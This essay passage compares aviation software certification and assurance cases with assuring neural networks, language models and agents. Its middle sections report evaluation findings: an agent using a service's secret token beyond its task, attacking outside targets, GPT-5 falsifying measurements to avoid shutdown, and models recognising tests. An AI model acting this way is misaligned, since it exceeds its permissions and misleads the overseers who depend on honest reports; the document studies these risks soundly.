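The Recommended Cruise Level network has a complete specification because the algorithm it replaces gives the right altitude for any input. Networks that interpret pictures are harder to specify. AVSI's contributors ask what the specification would be for recognising a pedestrian or a car, and they don't accept a set of labelled pictures as a substitute. An engineer can judge from a conventional specification how safe the specified behaviour is, but a training set doesn't guarantee how the network will behave in the unlimited range of scenes outside it.

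Developers can avoid much of this problem by specifying the result and not how to compute it. The distance estimator's requirement limits the error to 5% and doesn't mention pixels. This works as long as someone can measure the right answer independently.

A general-purpose language model has no such requirement, because its developer sells it for whatever uses customers think of. A customer can write requirements for one use, such as translating maintenance notes from German, and gather evidence for that use alone. That evidence would not show that the model can diagnose faults from the same notes.

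The difficulty with agents is how they treat actions that their requirements don't mention. In avionics, code without a requirement is a defect, so anything the requirements don't mention is forbidden. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes misaligned behaviour in its coding agents partly to the opposite assumption, that an action is allowed unless someone has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it. In one simulated task, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a running service's secret access token and used it to read Slack messages as that service. The request covered debugging, but nobody had given Astra permission to take the token.

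Writing down the missing limit can help a great deal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to be switched on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions left out whether the internet was out of bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly.

Conventional requirements are often incomplete too. HLR-21, for example, didn't cover what happens when pilots select a new altitude. The best approach for agents is therefore to specify limits on their actions and enforce them with permissions, rather than try to list everything an agent should do, though someone still has to think of each limit.

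### Reading and justifying each part

Conventional software assurance supports the claims that a program does what its requirements specify and that it does nothing else. AVSI's contributors say both claims depend on requirements-based testing together with engineers' ability to see inside the design. Engineers can still test a trained network against its requirements, but they lose most of their ability to see how it works inside.

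This also weakens a common aircraft-level protection. Manufacturers often run the same program on several computers so that the others can take over if one breaks down. This protects against hardware faults but relies on software assurance to keep the shared program correct. If three computers run the same distance estimator and it misjudges a narrow runway, all three will give the same wrong distance, and comparing their outputs will show no disagreement. AVSI's contributors warn that manufacturers may therefore have to change how they use redundancy.

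For a small network, a neural-network verifier can replace some of the reading by proving properties over whole ranges of inputs. Another option is to keep the network off the aircraft. AVSI's report describes using machine learning as a design aid, for example to tune the feedback loops in a flight-control system. The learning program produces a few numbers, and engineers put them into a conventional controller and verify it by conventional methods. Nobody has to explain why the program produced those numbers, because engineers know what each one does in the controller. The approach suits problems that already have a conventional solution.

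Neither option is available for a large language model, but many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text is part of the model's output and may not show how the model reached its answer, even though it looks like the justification a reviewer wants.

OpenAI tested whether models would follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one case, the instruction was to think about anything except the question. Astra's chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by a window, and its answer was still correct.

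The chain of thought remains useful on harder tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text. Reading the chain of thought is still a weaker check than a code review, because a reviewer who reads line 3 of the altitude alert is reading the instruction that the aircraft will carry out.

An agent's harness and permissions are ordinary software, so engineers can read and justify those parts as they would any other program.

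### Determinism, sampling and rounding

A frozen neural network always produces the same output from the same input if the computer does the arithmetic in the same way each time, because inference multiplies and adds fixed numbers. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the outputs of machine-learning systems as "neither random nor unpredictable". Many accounts say that certification fails for neural networks because they are non-deterministic, which is a mistake for frozen networks. Zietsman, for example, writes that a trained network does not satisfy the assumption that the same input gives the same output.

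The confusion probably comes from calling networks "probabilistic". When the distance estimator is within 5% on 99.4% of images, the 99.4% describes the set of images, not the network's chance of success each time it processes a given image. An engineer who repeats a failed test will see it fail again, as with conventional code.

Real variation between runs has several causes, and engineers can remove or reduce each one.

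| Cause | How it changes the result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Different random starting weights lead to a different network | Freeze one trained version |
| Sampling | Software picks each token at random from the model's probabilities | Always pick the likeliest token, or reuse the same random numbers |
| Rounding | The order of additions changes with the processor or the number of requests it handles together | Fix the hardware, precision and order |
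| Surroundings | A website, file or clock has changed since the last run | Replay the run against a recorded copy |

Sampling is a design choice. The model gives each possible token a score *z*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities using a setting called the temperature, *T*:

Probability of token *i* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / sum of exp(*zⱼ*/*T*) over all tokens *j*

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the first token 73% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, and at 0.1 almost always. A temperature of zero is shorthand for always picking the token with the highest score.

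Rounding can still change the answer at zero temperature. If two tokens have almost equal scores, adding the same numbers in a different order can reverse their ranking. The new token becomes part of the input for later tokens, so the rest of the answer may change too. A customer who uses a model on a supplier's computers usually cannot control the order, because the supplier may process each request together with different requests from other customers.

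An avionics manufacturer can control the hardware its neural network runs on, but has to check the network's move from the training computer to the aircraft. Cima and colleagues call it a fundamental requirement that the network's performance guarantees still hold after this move. They add that the network may need complex hardware, which brings its own risks.

Small variations between runs build up over an agent's steps. If each step has a 99% chance of matching the previous run, a 100-step run has a 37% chance of matching throughout (0.99¹⁰⁰). Engineers can still run an agent many times to estimate how often it fails, but one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

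### What a test shows about similar inputs

Repeatability is not enough, because testers also want to learn about inputs they have not tried. Trained networks differ more from conventional software in this respect. The altitude alert changes its output between 299 and 301 feet, but the limit is written in HLR-21, so testers know to look there. Nobody has written down where a network's output changes sharply. Liu and colleagues found such a point in their collision-avoidance network, where tiny changes to the inputs switched a strong left turn to a right turn. AVSI's report notes that changes too slight for people to see can cause errors in image networks, so a reviewer may think two pictures are the same test when the network treats them differently.

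Language models can be just as sensitive to wording. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a test in which GPT-5 takes measurements and reports them to an auditor. Honest reports could lead regulators to shut down the organisation. With an ordinary statement of its goal, GPT-5 falsified the measurements in 3.4% of runs. With a stronger statement, along the lines of "Your only goal is X; nothing else matters", the rate rose to 21%. A tester who tried only the milder wording would have badly underestimated how often GPT-5 could falsify measurements.

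Conventional programs can also fail at unexpected boundaries, as with a compiler bug that appears only above 32,767 feet. Testers find many of these boundaries by examining the code, data types and requirements. For a small neural network, a verifier can cover every input in a range. For a language model, testers can word each scenario in many ways and treat the versions as a sample. This gives an average failure rate over the kinds of wording they thought of, which is useful but does not show that any particular untested wording is safe.

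### Configuration and operating conditions

A frozen network meets this premise almost as well as conventional software does. AVSI's contributors give four reasons to be cautious about letting a network learn in service: engineers lose control of the configuration, new behaviour needs a new safety assessment, the system may learn something harmful, and crew training and procedures depend on consistent behaviour.

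Companies can freeze a language model's weights too, if the supplier allows it. The operating conditions are a greater problem, because users can send a general-purpose model almost any text and its developer can quickly put it to new uses. For example, OpenAI published the Astra system card on 3 September 2026 and on 29 September added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. In avionics, a new use can change the consequences of failure, and therefore the DAL, even if the code is identical, as with ADIMA in cabin and emergency lighting.

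Evidence from one group of users may not apply to another. OpenAI cautions that simulating its own staff's coding tasks is most useful for judging internal risk, because outside customers use the model differently. Agents can also change the conditions they operate in, for instance by editing files they will read later.

Aircraft also face changing conditions, such as new airports and unusual weather. Aviation handles this by defining an operational design domain (ODD), monitoring its limits and reassessing changes. An AI company can do the same for a narrow service, such as one that issues refunds of up to $200 for one airline. It also has an advantage over an aircraft manufacturer because it can rerun thousands of automated tests overnight on each new version. But a model open to any request has no stated domain to monitor.

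### Behaving differently under test

Conventional software can recognise a test only if someone writes code to do so. Volkswagen's diesel cars had code that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, a deception that became public in 2015. In avionics, a reviewer tracing that code back to its requirements would have found no legitimate requirement for it.

The small networks discussed here have little opportunity to do anything similar. ACAS Xu's networks receive five numbers about two aircraft, and those numbers look the same in a test as in flight. A network may do worse on real images than on simulated ones, but only because the images differ. An attacker could still hide a flaw that stays inactive during tests, so networks from outside suppliers need extra scrutiny.

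Language models receive text as input, and text from a test often contains clues that it is a test. Researchers call a model's ability to detect that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", without implying that the model is conscious. They usually measure it by counting how often the model's chain of thought mentions a test.

In 2025 Apollo Research found that GPT-5 reasoned about how its behaviour would be graded in 48% of samples. In 14% of samples, it reasoned that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Samples that mentioned an alignment test contained less deception, but a second analysis showed that differences between the test scenarios explained this pattern. Apollo had at first thought that recognising the test might make GPT-5 more honest.

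Suppose an AI system is run 1,000 times in each of two scenarios, and recognising the test doesn't change how often it deceives in either.

| Scenario | Runs that mention a test | Deception rate | Deceptive runs that mention a test | Other deceptive runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious test, little temptation | 400 | 1% | 4 | 6 |
| Subtle test, strong temptation | 50 | 10% | 5 | 95 |

Across the scenarios combined, 9 of the 450 runs that mention a test are deceptive (2%), compared with 101 of the other 1,550 (6.5%). Most of the runs that mention a test come from the scenario with little temptation to deceive, so the lower rate doesn't show that recognizing a test prevents deception. Apollo found no significant link between mentioning a test and deceiving within most of its own scenarios. In one, GPT-5 was more likely to deceive when its reasoning mentioned an alignment test.

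Experiments that change a model's reasoning provide more direct evidence, and their results are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) summarises several. Schoen and colleagues (OpenAI and Apollo Research, 2025) found that adding or removing reasoning about evaluation changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

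Newer models voice awareness of being evaluated often enough to limit what evaluators can conclude. OpenAI reports that Apollo found such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at the "xhigh" reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at "xhigh". In one scenario, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given the high awareness and the short time for testing.

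A simple calculation shows why a large number of runs does not settle the matter. Suppose a model recognises a fraction *a* of tests and always behaves well when it does. If its rate of misbehaviour is otherwise *r*, the measured rate *m* will be:

*m* = (1 − *a*) × *r*, so *r* = *m* / (1 − *a*)

If the measured rate *m* is 0.17%, *r* is 0.34% when the model recognises half the tests and 17% when it recognises 99% of them. More runs would measure *m* more precisely but would not help estimate *a*, the share of tests the model recognises.

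The share of samples that mention a test is only a lower limit on *a*, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues report that the UK AISI compared two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned a test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%, so anyone who looked only at unprompted mentions would have concluded that recognition had become rarer.

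Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that in each of six open-weight models, a simple calculation on the model's internal values could distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of evaluation awareness. The internal signal also poorly predicted which answers would mention a test.

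Such internal measurements are not yet reliable enough to test whether a model recognises an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. They applied three families of methods for reading a model's internal values, without using the symbol's meaning. None could reliably predict when the symbol would appear, even though the model relied on fairly obvious clues.

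The best reply is that a model can recognise a test without behaving differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes that detecting a test, behaving differently and being open to outside control are only weakly linked, although its detailed study of behaviour covers a single model. Apollo's second analysis of GPT-5 also supports this reply. But a link that is weak on average could still be strong in the rare cases that matter most, and an applicant for avionics certification would have to rule that out.

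Evaluators can also make tests more like ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept the conversations unchanged and had Astra produce a new final turn. Another language model simulated the responses of Astra's tools. When a judge model was asked to identify the real version, it picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

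Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate was far lower than in Apollo's scenarios. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and Sol received 73. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness that appears in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unspoken awareness might.

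Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In the UK AISI's hacking exercises, Astra often raised the possibility in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it correctly concludes that they are fake, the 60 attacks overstate the danger. However, OpenAI cautions that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their scope. A model that mistakes real systems for simulated ones could be as dangerous as one that behaves well only during tests.

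Evaluators have begun to withhold judgement because of this problem. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model's reasoning mentioned evaluation so often that the results were unreliable.

### An authority that can refuse

If an aviation authority refuses to approve a product, the applicant cannot sell it for its intended use. After approval, manufacturers have to report serious defects, and separate agencies investigate accidents. When a problem is found on one aircraft, the authority can order every operator of that aircraft type to repair it.

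A neural network on an aircraft is subject to all of this. Recommended Cruise Level went through the FAA's ordinary process. The draft standard goes no higher than DAL C, which shows that the committee is willing to leave whole classes of use without an accepted method.

In certification, a product has to wait if the evidence is found to be insufficient. Outside such regulated products, the developer normally decides when to release a language model. Apollo had three days to evaluate Astra, including two with high-volume access to a version with a visible chain of thought. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra's awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5. Apollo said its results were not substantial evidence either way. To its credit, OpenAI published this judgement, and it released Astra on the basis of its own wider evaluations.

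Two recent measures would bring in outside auditors. Illinois Senate Bill 315 includes audit duties for AI developers. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Unlike a legal duty, which binds a company even if it changes its mind, the accord depends on the companies' continued cooperation and on public pressure.

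Requiring or promising an audit is not equivalent to certification. An auditor can find that a company has followed its own safety plan perfectly even if the plan sets no limit on the product's risk. For an audit to work like an aviation approval, the auditor would need access to the evidence, a standard to judge it against, and a rule that stops release when the evidence falls short.

Aviation oversight is not fully independent either. The FAA authorises some employees of manufacturers to check compliance on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to check everything itself. AI companies also learn from failures without an authority, and can replay thousands of past tasks on a corrected model within days. But no outside body can require every company to act on a lesson that only one has learned. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI could tighten only its own sandboxes.

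### Does the practice work?

Airline travel has become far safer since the 1960s, while computers have taken over more of the work. AVSI's contributors present no data for their view that existing methods are very effective against software design errors, and good data would be hard to obtain.

DO-178C's contribution to aviation safety is hard to separate from the effects of other changes. Engines became more reliable, crews got better training, and aircraft gained equipment that warns of terrain and other traffic. Nobody has run one fleet with DO-178C and a comparable fleet without it. Avionics companies also tend to employ experienced engineers, who might write good software under another standard.

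Years of safe flight provide some direct evidence. Suppose one aircraft type has flown 300 million hours without a catastrophic software error. By the 3/*T* rule, the error rate is below one in 100 million hours with 95% confidence. That bound is ten times higher than the limit for catastrophic failure conditions, and the software will have changed during those hours. It is still much stronger evidence than is available for most AI systems about any serious harm.

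#### The 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX show what the practice can miss. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function, moved the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. On any flight, MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two such sensors. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it.

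Boeing's MCAS software activated on faulty sensor data on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. As far as investigators could tell, the software did what its requirements specified. The errors were in the requirements and the safety assessment behind them. Boeing had classed unintended activation in normal flight as a major failure condition, not a catastrophic one, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the sensor failure, which also sets off several confusing cockpit alerts.

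A complete trace table would not have revealed the mistake, because engineers could trace the requirement "use one sensor" to code and tests, and every test could pass.

A related defect was the kind that tracing is meant to catch. The aircraft was supposed to have an alert for disagreement between the two sensors. Boeing said in 2019 that the display software did not meet this requirement, because the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator. Boeing's engineers had found the mismatch in 2017, after deliveries began, but the company put off correcting it.

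The certification process failed before the accidents, but afterwards the authorities forced the manufacturer to correct MCAS by refusing to let the aircraft fly. They grounded the 737 MAX worldwide in March 2019, and the FAA did not allow it to return to service until November 2020. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once for each event.

#### What the record supports

The case is a good reason not to treat DO-178C compliance as proof of safety, but it does little to discredit the standard itself. Checking software against its requirements cannot fix a wrong requirement and was not designed to. The standard's individual steps also have a clear purpose, even without a controlled experiment. For example, the upward trace exposes line 4 of the altitude alert, and requirements-based tests expose a missing "or C".

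Aviation earned its safety record using a combination of written requirements, readable code, fixed configurations and an authority that could refuse certification. A company that adopts trace tables for a language model has only one part of that system, so it cannot cite aviation's record as evidence that the model is safe. An otherwise conventional aircraft with a small frozen neural network keeps most of the system, so the record is more relevant there, although there has been too little service experience to confirm this.

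### Which premises hold for which system

The table assumes that the small network runs on an aircraft and takes a few numerical inputs, and that the language model and the agent are not part of any regulated product.

| Premise | Small frozen network | General-purpose language model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can write down the function | Holds | Fails, except for a narrow use | Holds for some limits on actions, but rarely for the whole task |
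| Engineers can read and justify each part | Fails for the weights; proofs can replace some of the reading | Fails | Fails for the model; holds for permissions and other conventional code |
| A test is evidence about repeated runs | Holds if the arithmetic is fixed | Holds only without random sampling and with fixed arithmetic | Holds only if the surroundings are also the same |
| A test is evidence about similar inputs | Holds where a proof covers them | Weak; many wordings give only an average | Weak, and weaker over long tasks |
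| Configuration and conditions stay fixed | Holds | Configuration can; conditions do not | Configuration can with effort; conditions do not |
| Testing does not change behaviour | Holds, unless someone has tampered with the network | In doubt | In doubt |
| An authority can refuse and learns from failures | Holds | Fails in most places | Fails in most places |
| The practice is known to work | Plausible, with little experience so far | No comparable record | No comparable record |

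## Arguing for safety directly instead of following prescribed steps

An applicant who can't meet some of DO-178C's objectives, such as those on tracing low-level requirements to code, may propose another method. The authority will ask why the new method gives as much assurance as the old one. The applicant can answer by stating everything that has to be true for the system to be safe and giving evidence for each statement. Engineers call the result an assurance case, or a safety case if it deals only with safety.

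### The argument implicit in DO-178C

Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the assurance case that DO-178C implies but doesn't include. Each of their arguments has a conclusion, premises that support it, and a warrant that explains why the premises are enough. The lowest-level premises rest on known facts, such as test results.

At DAL D, the main conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. It rests on two premises: the high-level requirements satisfactorily refine the system requirements, and the compiled program satisfies the high-level requirements. Both are necessary, because a program could meet HLR-21 and still fail to meet SYS-7 if HLR-21 gave the wrong margin.

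Holloway and Graydon put the reasons for trusting this evidence in a separate confidence argument. At DAL D, these reasons concern planning, checks on the verification work, configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the certification authority.

This division helps explain why DO-178C requires traceability. The links between system requirements and high-level requirements support the main argument. The links to low-level requirements and source code, which are required from DAL C upward, support the confidence argument, as does structural coverage. Holloway and Graydon first put low-level requirements in the main argument for DAL C, then moved them to the confidence argument, and several DO-178C experts agreed with the change. On this reading, the altitude alert is acceptable because it does what SYS-7 requires, and the link from LLR-58 to line 3 is a reason to believe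 it does.

A neural network without low-level requirements therefore lacks one source of confidence, but it could still satisfy the main argument. The applicant can offer a substitute, such as a proof or more extensive tests. It is hard to show that the substitute is strong enough, because DO-178C rarely explains how much confidence each step provides. It doesn't even define "accurate" requirements, so Holloway and Graydon had to assume that its users agree on a definition.

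Holloway and Graydon also reconstructed the argument in DO-330, whose purpose is to give at least as much confidence in a tool as in the process it replaces. An applicant could apply the same criterion to any substitute for a DO-178C objective. They concluded that an alternative to DO-178C based on assurance cases seems feasible.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

A working group that began with FAA workshops reduced the aims of existing standards to three Overarching Properties. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, published their definitions:

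- **Intent:** the product's defined intended behaviour is "correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior".
- **Correctness:** the implementation, meaning the finished item, is "correct with respect to its defined intended behavior" under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** if the defined intended behaviour doesn't require some part of the implementation, that part has "no unacceptable impact".

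The desired behaviour consists of the stakeholders' needs and constraints, including those from regulations and the safety assessment. The defined intended behaviour is the written record of these. Foreseeable operating conditions include all known normal and abnormal conditions, and an unacceptable impact is one that compromises the safety assessment. A product must have all three properties to be approved.

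If the altitude alert's 300-foot margin were too wide for safety, it would violate intent. Line 4 violates correctness because it silences an alert that HLR-21 requires. The leftover line that adds one to a counter raises a question of innocuity. Developers following DO-178C would normally remove it because it traces to no requirement. Under the Overarching Properties, they could keep it if they showed that it could never do harm, for example by overflowing the counter or slowing the program.

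The table shows roughly how the conventional evidence relates to the three properties.

| Conventional evidence | Property it mainly supports |
|---|---|
| Validation of requirements; safety review of derived requirements | Intent |
| Links down from requirements to code and tests; test results | Correctness |
| Links up from code to requirements; analysis of code that the tests missed | Innocuity |
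| Tool qualification | Whichever property the tool's output supports |

Engineers can also apply the properties to a tool. For the coverage analyser, intent means that the operational requirements include every operator the programmers use, such as "and then". Correctness means that the analyser measures coverage as required, and innocuity means that its other functions don't spoil the result. *From Skepticism to Understanding* (Daw and Holloway, 2025) lists three studies that apply the properties to tools, including one on a code generator at TQL-1.

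Innocuity is the most useful property for neural networks. Nobody can identify which of the distance estimator's weights are unnecessary, but engineers may be able to show that the network's unexpected outputs can't harm the aircraft.

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) objects that the properties are too abstract to be a complete, usable means of compliance. This is true of the three sentences on their own, so applicants have to turn them into specific claims. Daw and Holloway show how this could work for robustness. The required degree of robustness belongs in the requirements (intent), tests show whether the network achieves it (correctness), and a further argument covers inputs beyond the tested range (innocuity).

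Daw and Holloway also reply that real and realistic projects are using the properties successfully. One of their examples is a neural network from GE that monitors the battery in a flight recorder's backup power supply. They report that its developers established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because they doubted whether the data were representative. Finding that gap was useful, but the gap also means that the network did not qualify for approval. However, in the version of the argument that *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) gives for this system, innocuity follows only if the network also has correctness.

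### A runway alignment system treated as DAL A

GE's engineers then tried a harder case in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, published in July 2026. The paper describes a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the centre of the runway after touchdown. They assumed DAL A for research purposes because failure could be catastrophic. No authority has approved the system.

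Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a separate perception unit. Each unit has an input filter, which rejects images unlike the training data, and a neural network. The network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its angle to the runway. A flight management system combines the three results and sends commands to the autopilot.

The network is small. Other researchers had trained it on 179,327 images from a flight simulator, each reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. All the images came from a camera on the right wing of one type of aircraft, on one runway. On test images, the network's average squared error was four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions.

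The study gives four sample requirements:

| Level | Requirement, in short |
|---|---|
| System | The perception unit computes the angle between the aircraft's centreline and the runway's |
| High-level | The network computes this angle when it receives a filtered image |
| Low-level (derived) | The training data include all known non-adversarial input variations that can affect the output |
| Flight management system | The system announces a failure if all three units disagree for ten cycles in a row |

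An ordinary trace check would find gaps here. The network also computes the sideways distance, but neither the system requirement nor the high-level requirement mentions it. Neither requirement limits the error in the angle, so a network that was always wrong by 20° would still count as computing it. The requirements are only illustrations, but these gaps show that an assurance case still needs the conventional checks on requirements.

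GE's engineers wrote one argument for each property. They let applicants choose the evidence, so the last column gives examples.

| Property | Main premises | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements are correct, complete and verifiable; the development data suit the operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples; the network is not used outside its intended scope | Reviews by stakeholders, independent checks of labels, tests of the input filter |
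| Correctness | The training process and the qualification data are suitable; the network meets its requirements both after training and once installed | Training records, comparisons of the data with operating conditions, tests of both versions |
| Innocuity | The safety assessment identifies every failure condition of the component; requirements on the component, or on the equipment that receives its output, deal with each one | Hazard analysis, tests in which the units disagree |

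The developers and the people who qualify the network must use separate data. This prevents the problem in the runway-sign study, where test results influenced later training.

The innocuity argument works by contradiction. If the engineers have identified and dealt with every way the component could cause harm, no part of it can have an unacceptable impact, even if no one can say what that part does. Paul and colleagues called their 2023 version of this reasoning an ad hoc solution. The argument is logically valid, but it depends heavily on the list of failure conditions being complete, which GE's engineers acknowledge is hard to prove for systems operating in the real world.

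They reduce the difficulty by defining a failure condition broadly, as any behaviour of the network that could contribute to a failure of the larger system. A wrong estimate on an ordinary image therefore counts, whatever its cause. The network can't detect such an error itself, so the engineers added the second and third units and the requirement to announce disagreement.

That protection fails if two units agree on the same wrong angle, because the requirement doesn't call for an announcement then, even if the third unit is right. All three could also agree on a wrong angle if their networks had learned from the same runway and relied on its width or markings. The safety case would need evidence that the units fail independently, which is as hard to obtain here as it was for the two runway-sign networks.

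Ten cycles may also be too long. An aircraft rolling at 100 knots and pointing 5° away from the centreline drifts about 4.5 metres before the announcement if each cycle lasts a tenth of a second. At one cycle a second, the rate at which the simulator recorded the training images, it drifts about 45 metres, which takes it off most runways. In the version with no human supervisor, the announcement helps only if another system can take over, so a safe fallback is needed, as in run-time assurance.

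GE's engineers assume that others will use conventional standards to verify the image processing before the network and the flight management system after it. They also leave open how to recognise abnormal images, estimate a network's probability of failure and test whether data are representative. These gaps are serious because the input filter has to recognise abnormal images and the correctness argument depends on representative data. The study therefore sets out what an applicant would have to prove at DAL A, but does not show that anyone can yet prove it.

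NASA's 2024 list for machine-learnt components describes the evidence to collect, and GE's arguments set out the claims that the evidence has to support. An applicant could use the two together, for instance by offering coverage of the input space as evidence that the qualification data are suitable.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Other industries have used safety cases for decades. After a 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, Britain began requiring offshore operators to submit a safety case to a regulator. Holloway and Graydon quote a common definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

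Engineers have adapted the method to machine learning. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes one adaptation, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which offers a process and reusable argument patterns. A team using such patterns has to argue that its data are appropriate, that it designed and trained the network properly, and that its tests verify the result.

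Researchers have also proposed safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They usually argue for one or more of these claims:

| Claim | Typical evidence | How the claim could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't cause the harm | It fails at the necessary tasks in tests | A better harness would let it succeed |
| Safeguards would prevent the harm | Testers fail to get past permissions and monitors | The testers missed a route |
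| The model won't try to cause the harm | It rarely misbehaves in tests | It behaves differently when it recognises a test |

Arguments about safeguards are the closest to conventional avionics, because they can rest on software that engineers can read. For the bug-fixing agent, a company might claim that no run will change a file its ticket doesn't list. The premises would be that PC-2 controls every way of changing a file, that it blocks changes to every unlisted file, and that the agent can't alter PC-2 or the ticket. Engineers can support all three through code review and tests without explaining the model's weights.

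A claim that a general-purpose model is safe for every use is much harder to support, because the developer has no full record of the desired behaviour, which is needed to show intent, or of the operating conditions, which are needed to show correctness. A useful safety case therefore has to specify a particular harm or use.

A developer has to write the safety case for a training run before the finished model exists. Daw and Holloway list an existing implementation among the things an applicant needs before showing that a system has the Overarching Properties. The developer can't meet that condition for the finished model, but can argue that the computers are isolated, that monitors will detect specified warning signs, and that someone will stop the run if those signs appear. Because the model changes during training, the developer would have to test it at intervals and check that the argument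 still holds.

Frontier developers can borrow the structure of a safety case from offshore oil and nuclear power. They can also borrow aviation's practice of tying evidence to one configuration and one set of conditions. In those industries, a regulator also judges the evidence. A developer that writes and accepts its own safety case lacks that outside review.

### Persuasive arguments and sound ones

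Critics of safety cases worry that a free-form argument is easier to make persuasive than sound. The people who write it usually want approval, so they may look for evidence that supports their conclusion and stop when they have enough to convince a reviewer.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. He concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire hazard.

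Long arguments can also inspire too much confidence. Paul and colleagues' 2023 argument has ten premises. If engineers were 95% sure of each one, and their doubts were independent, they should be only about 60% sure that all ten were true (0.95¹⁰). A reviewer who checks the premises one at a time may find each convincing and not notice how the doubts add up. Holloway and Graydon note that specialists still disagree about whether to put numbers on the strength of an argument.

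The Overarching Properties working group tried to write fixed criteria for judging arguments, which would be the most obvious safeguard. Case studies in 2018 found problems with this approach, so the group published the properties without the criteria. Applicants must instead define criteria for their own evidence and show that they have met them. This works best if the authority agrees to the criteria before the applicant sees the results.

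Reviewers can also look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. "Every training image shows the same runway" is a defeater for the claim that GE's three units protect against a wrong estimate. The applicant would have to answer it with new evidence, such as tests on many other runways, or withdraw the claim. Looking for defeaters is most useful when the reviewers are independent and have enough time and technical knowledge.

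Software can help with routine checks of assurance cases. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes reusable pieces of argument that experts have approved in advance, and rules for finding inconsistent claims and missing elements. A program using such rules could report that a listed hazard has no requirement, but it couldn't discover an unlisted hazard. Daw and Holloway advise against automating assurance cases for a new technology until applicants and authorities understand what good reasoning about it looks like.

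Another precaution is to use free-form arguments only where existing standards don't fit. GE's engineers apply the Overarching Properties to the neural-network component and allow conventional standards for everything else, which reduces the amount of unfamiliar reasoning reviewers have to check.

The objection applies to prescribed steps as well, because DO-178C also depends on an argument, much of it unwritten. DO-178C has the advantage of long experience with conventional software, but nobody has such experience with DAL A neural networks. For these networks, a written argument is the better starting point because reviewers can at least see what they are being asked to believe. Daw and Holloway consider fixed objectives suitable for mature technologies. If several applicants win approval with similar arguments and their systems perform well in service, the authorities could turn the shared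 premises into objectives and publish the reason for each one, which was not done for DO-178C.
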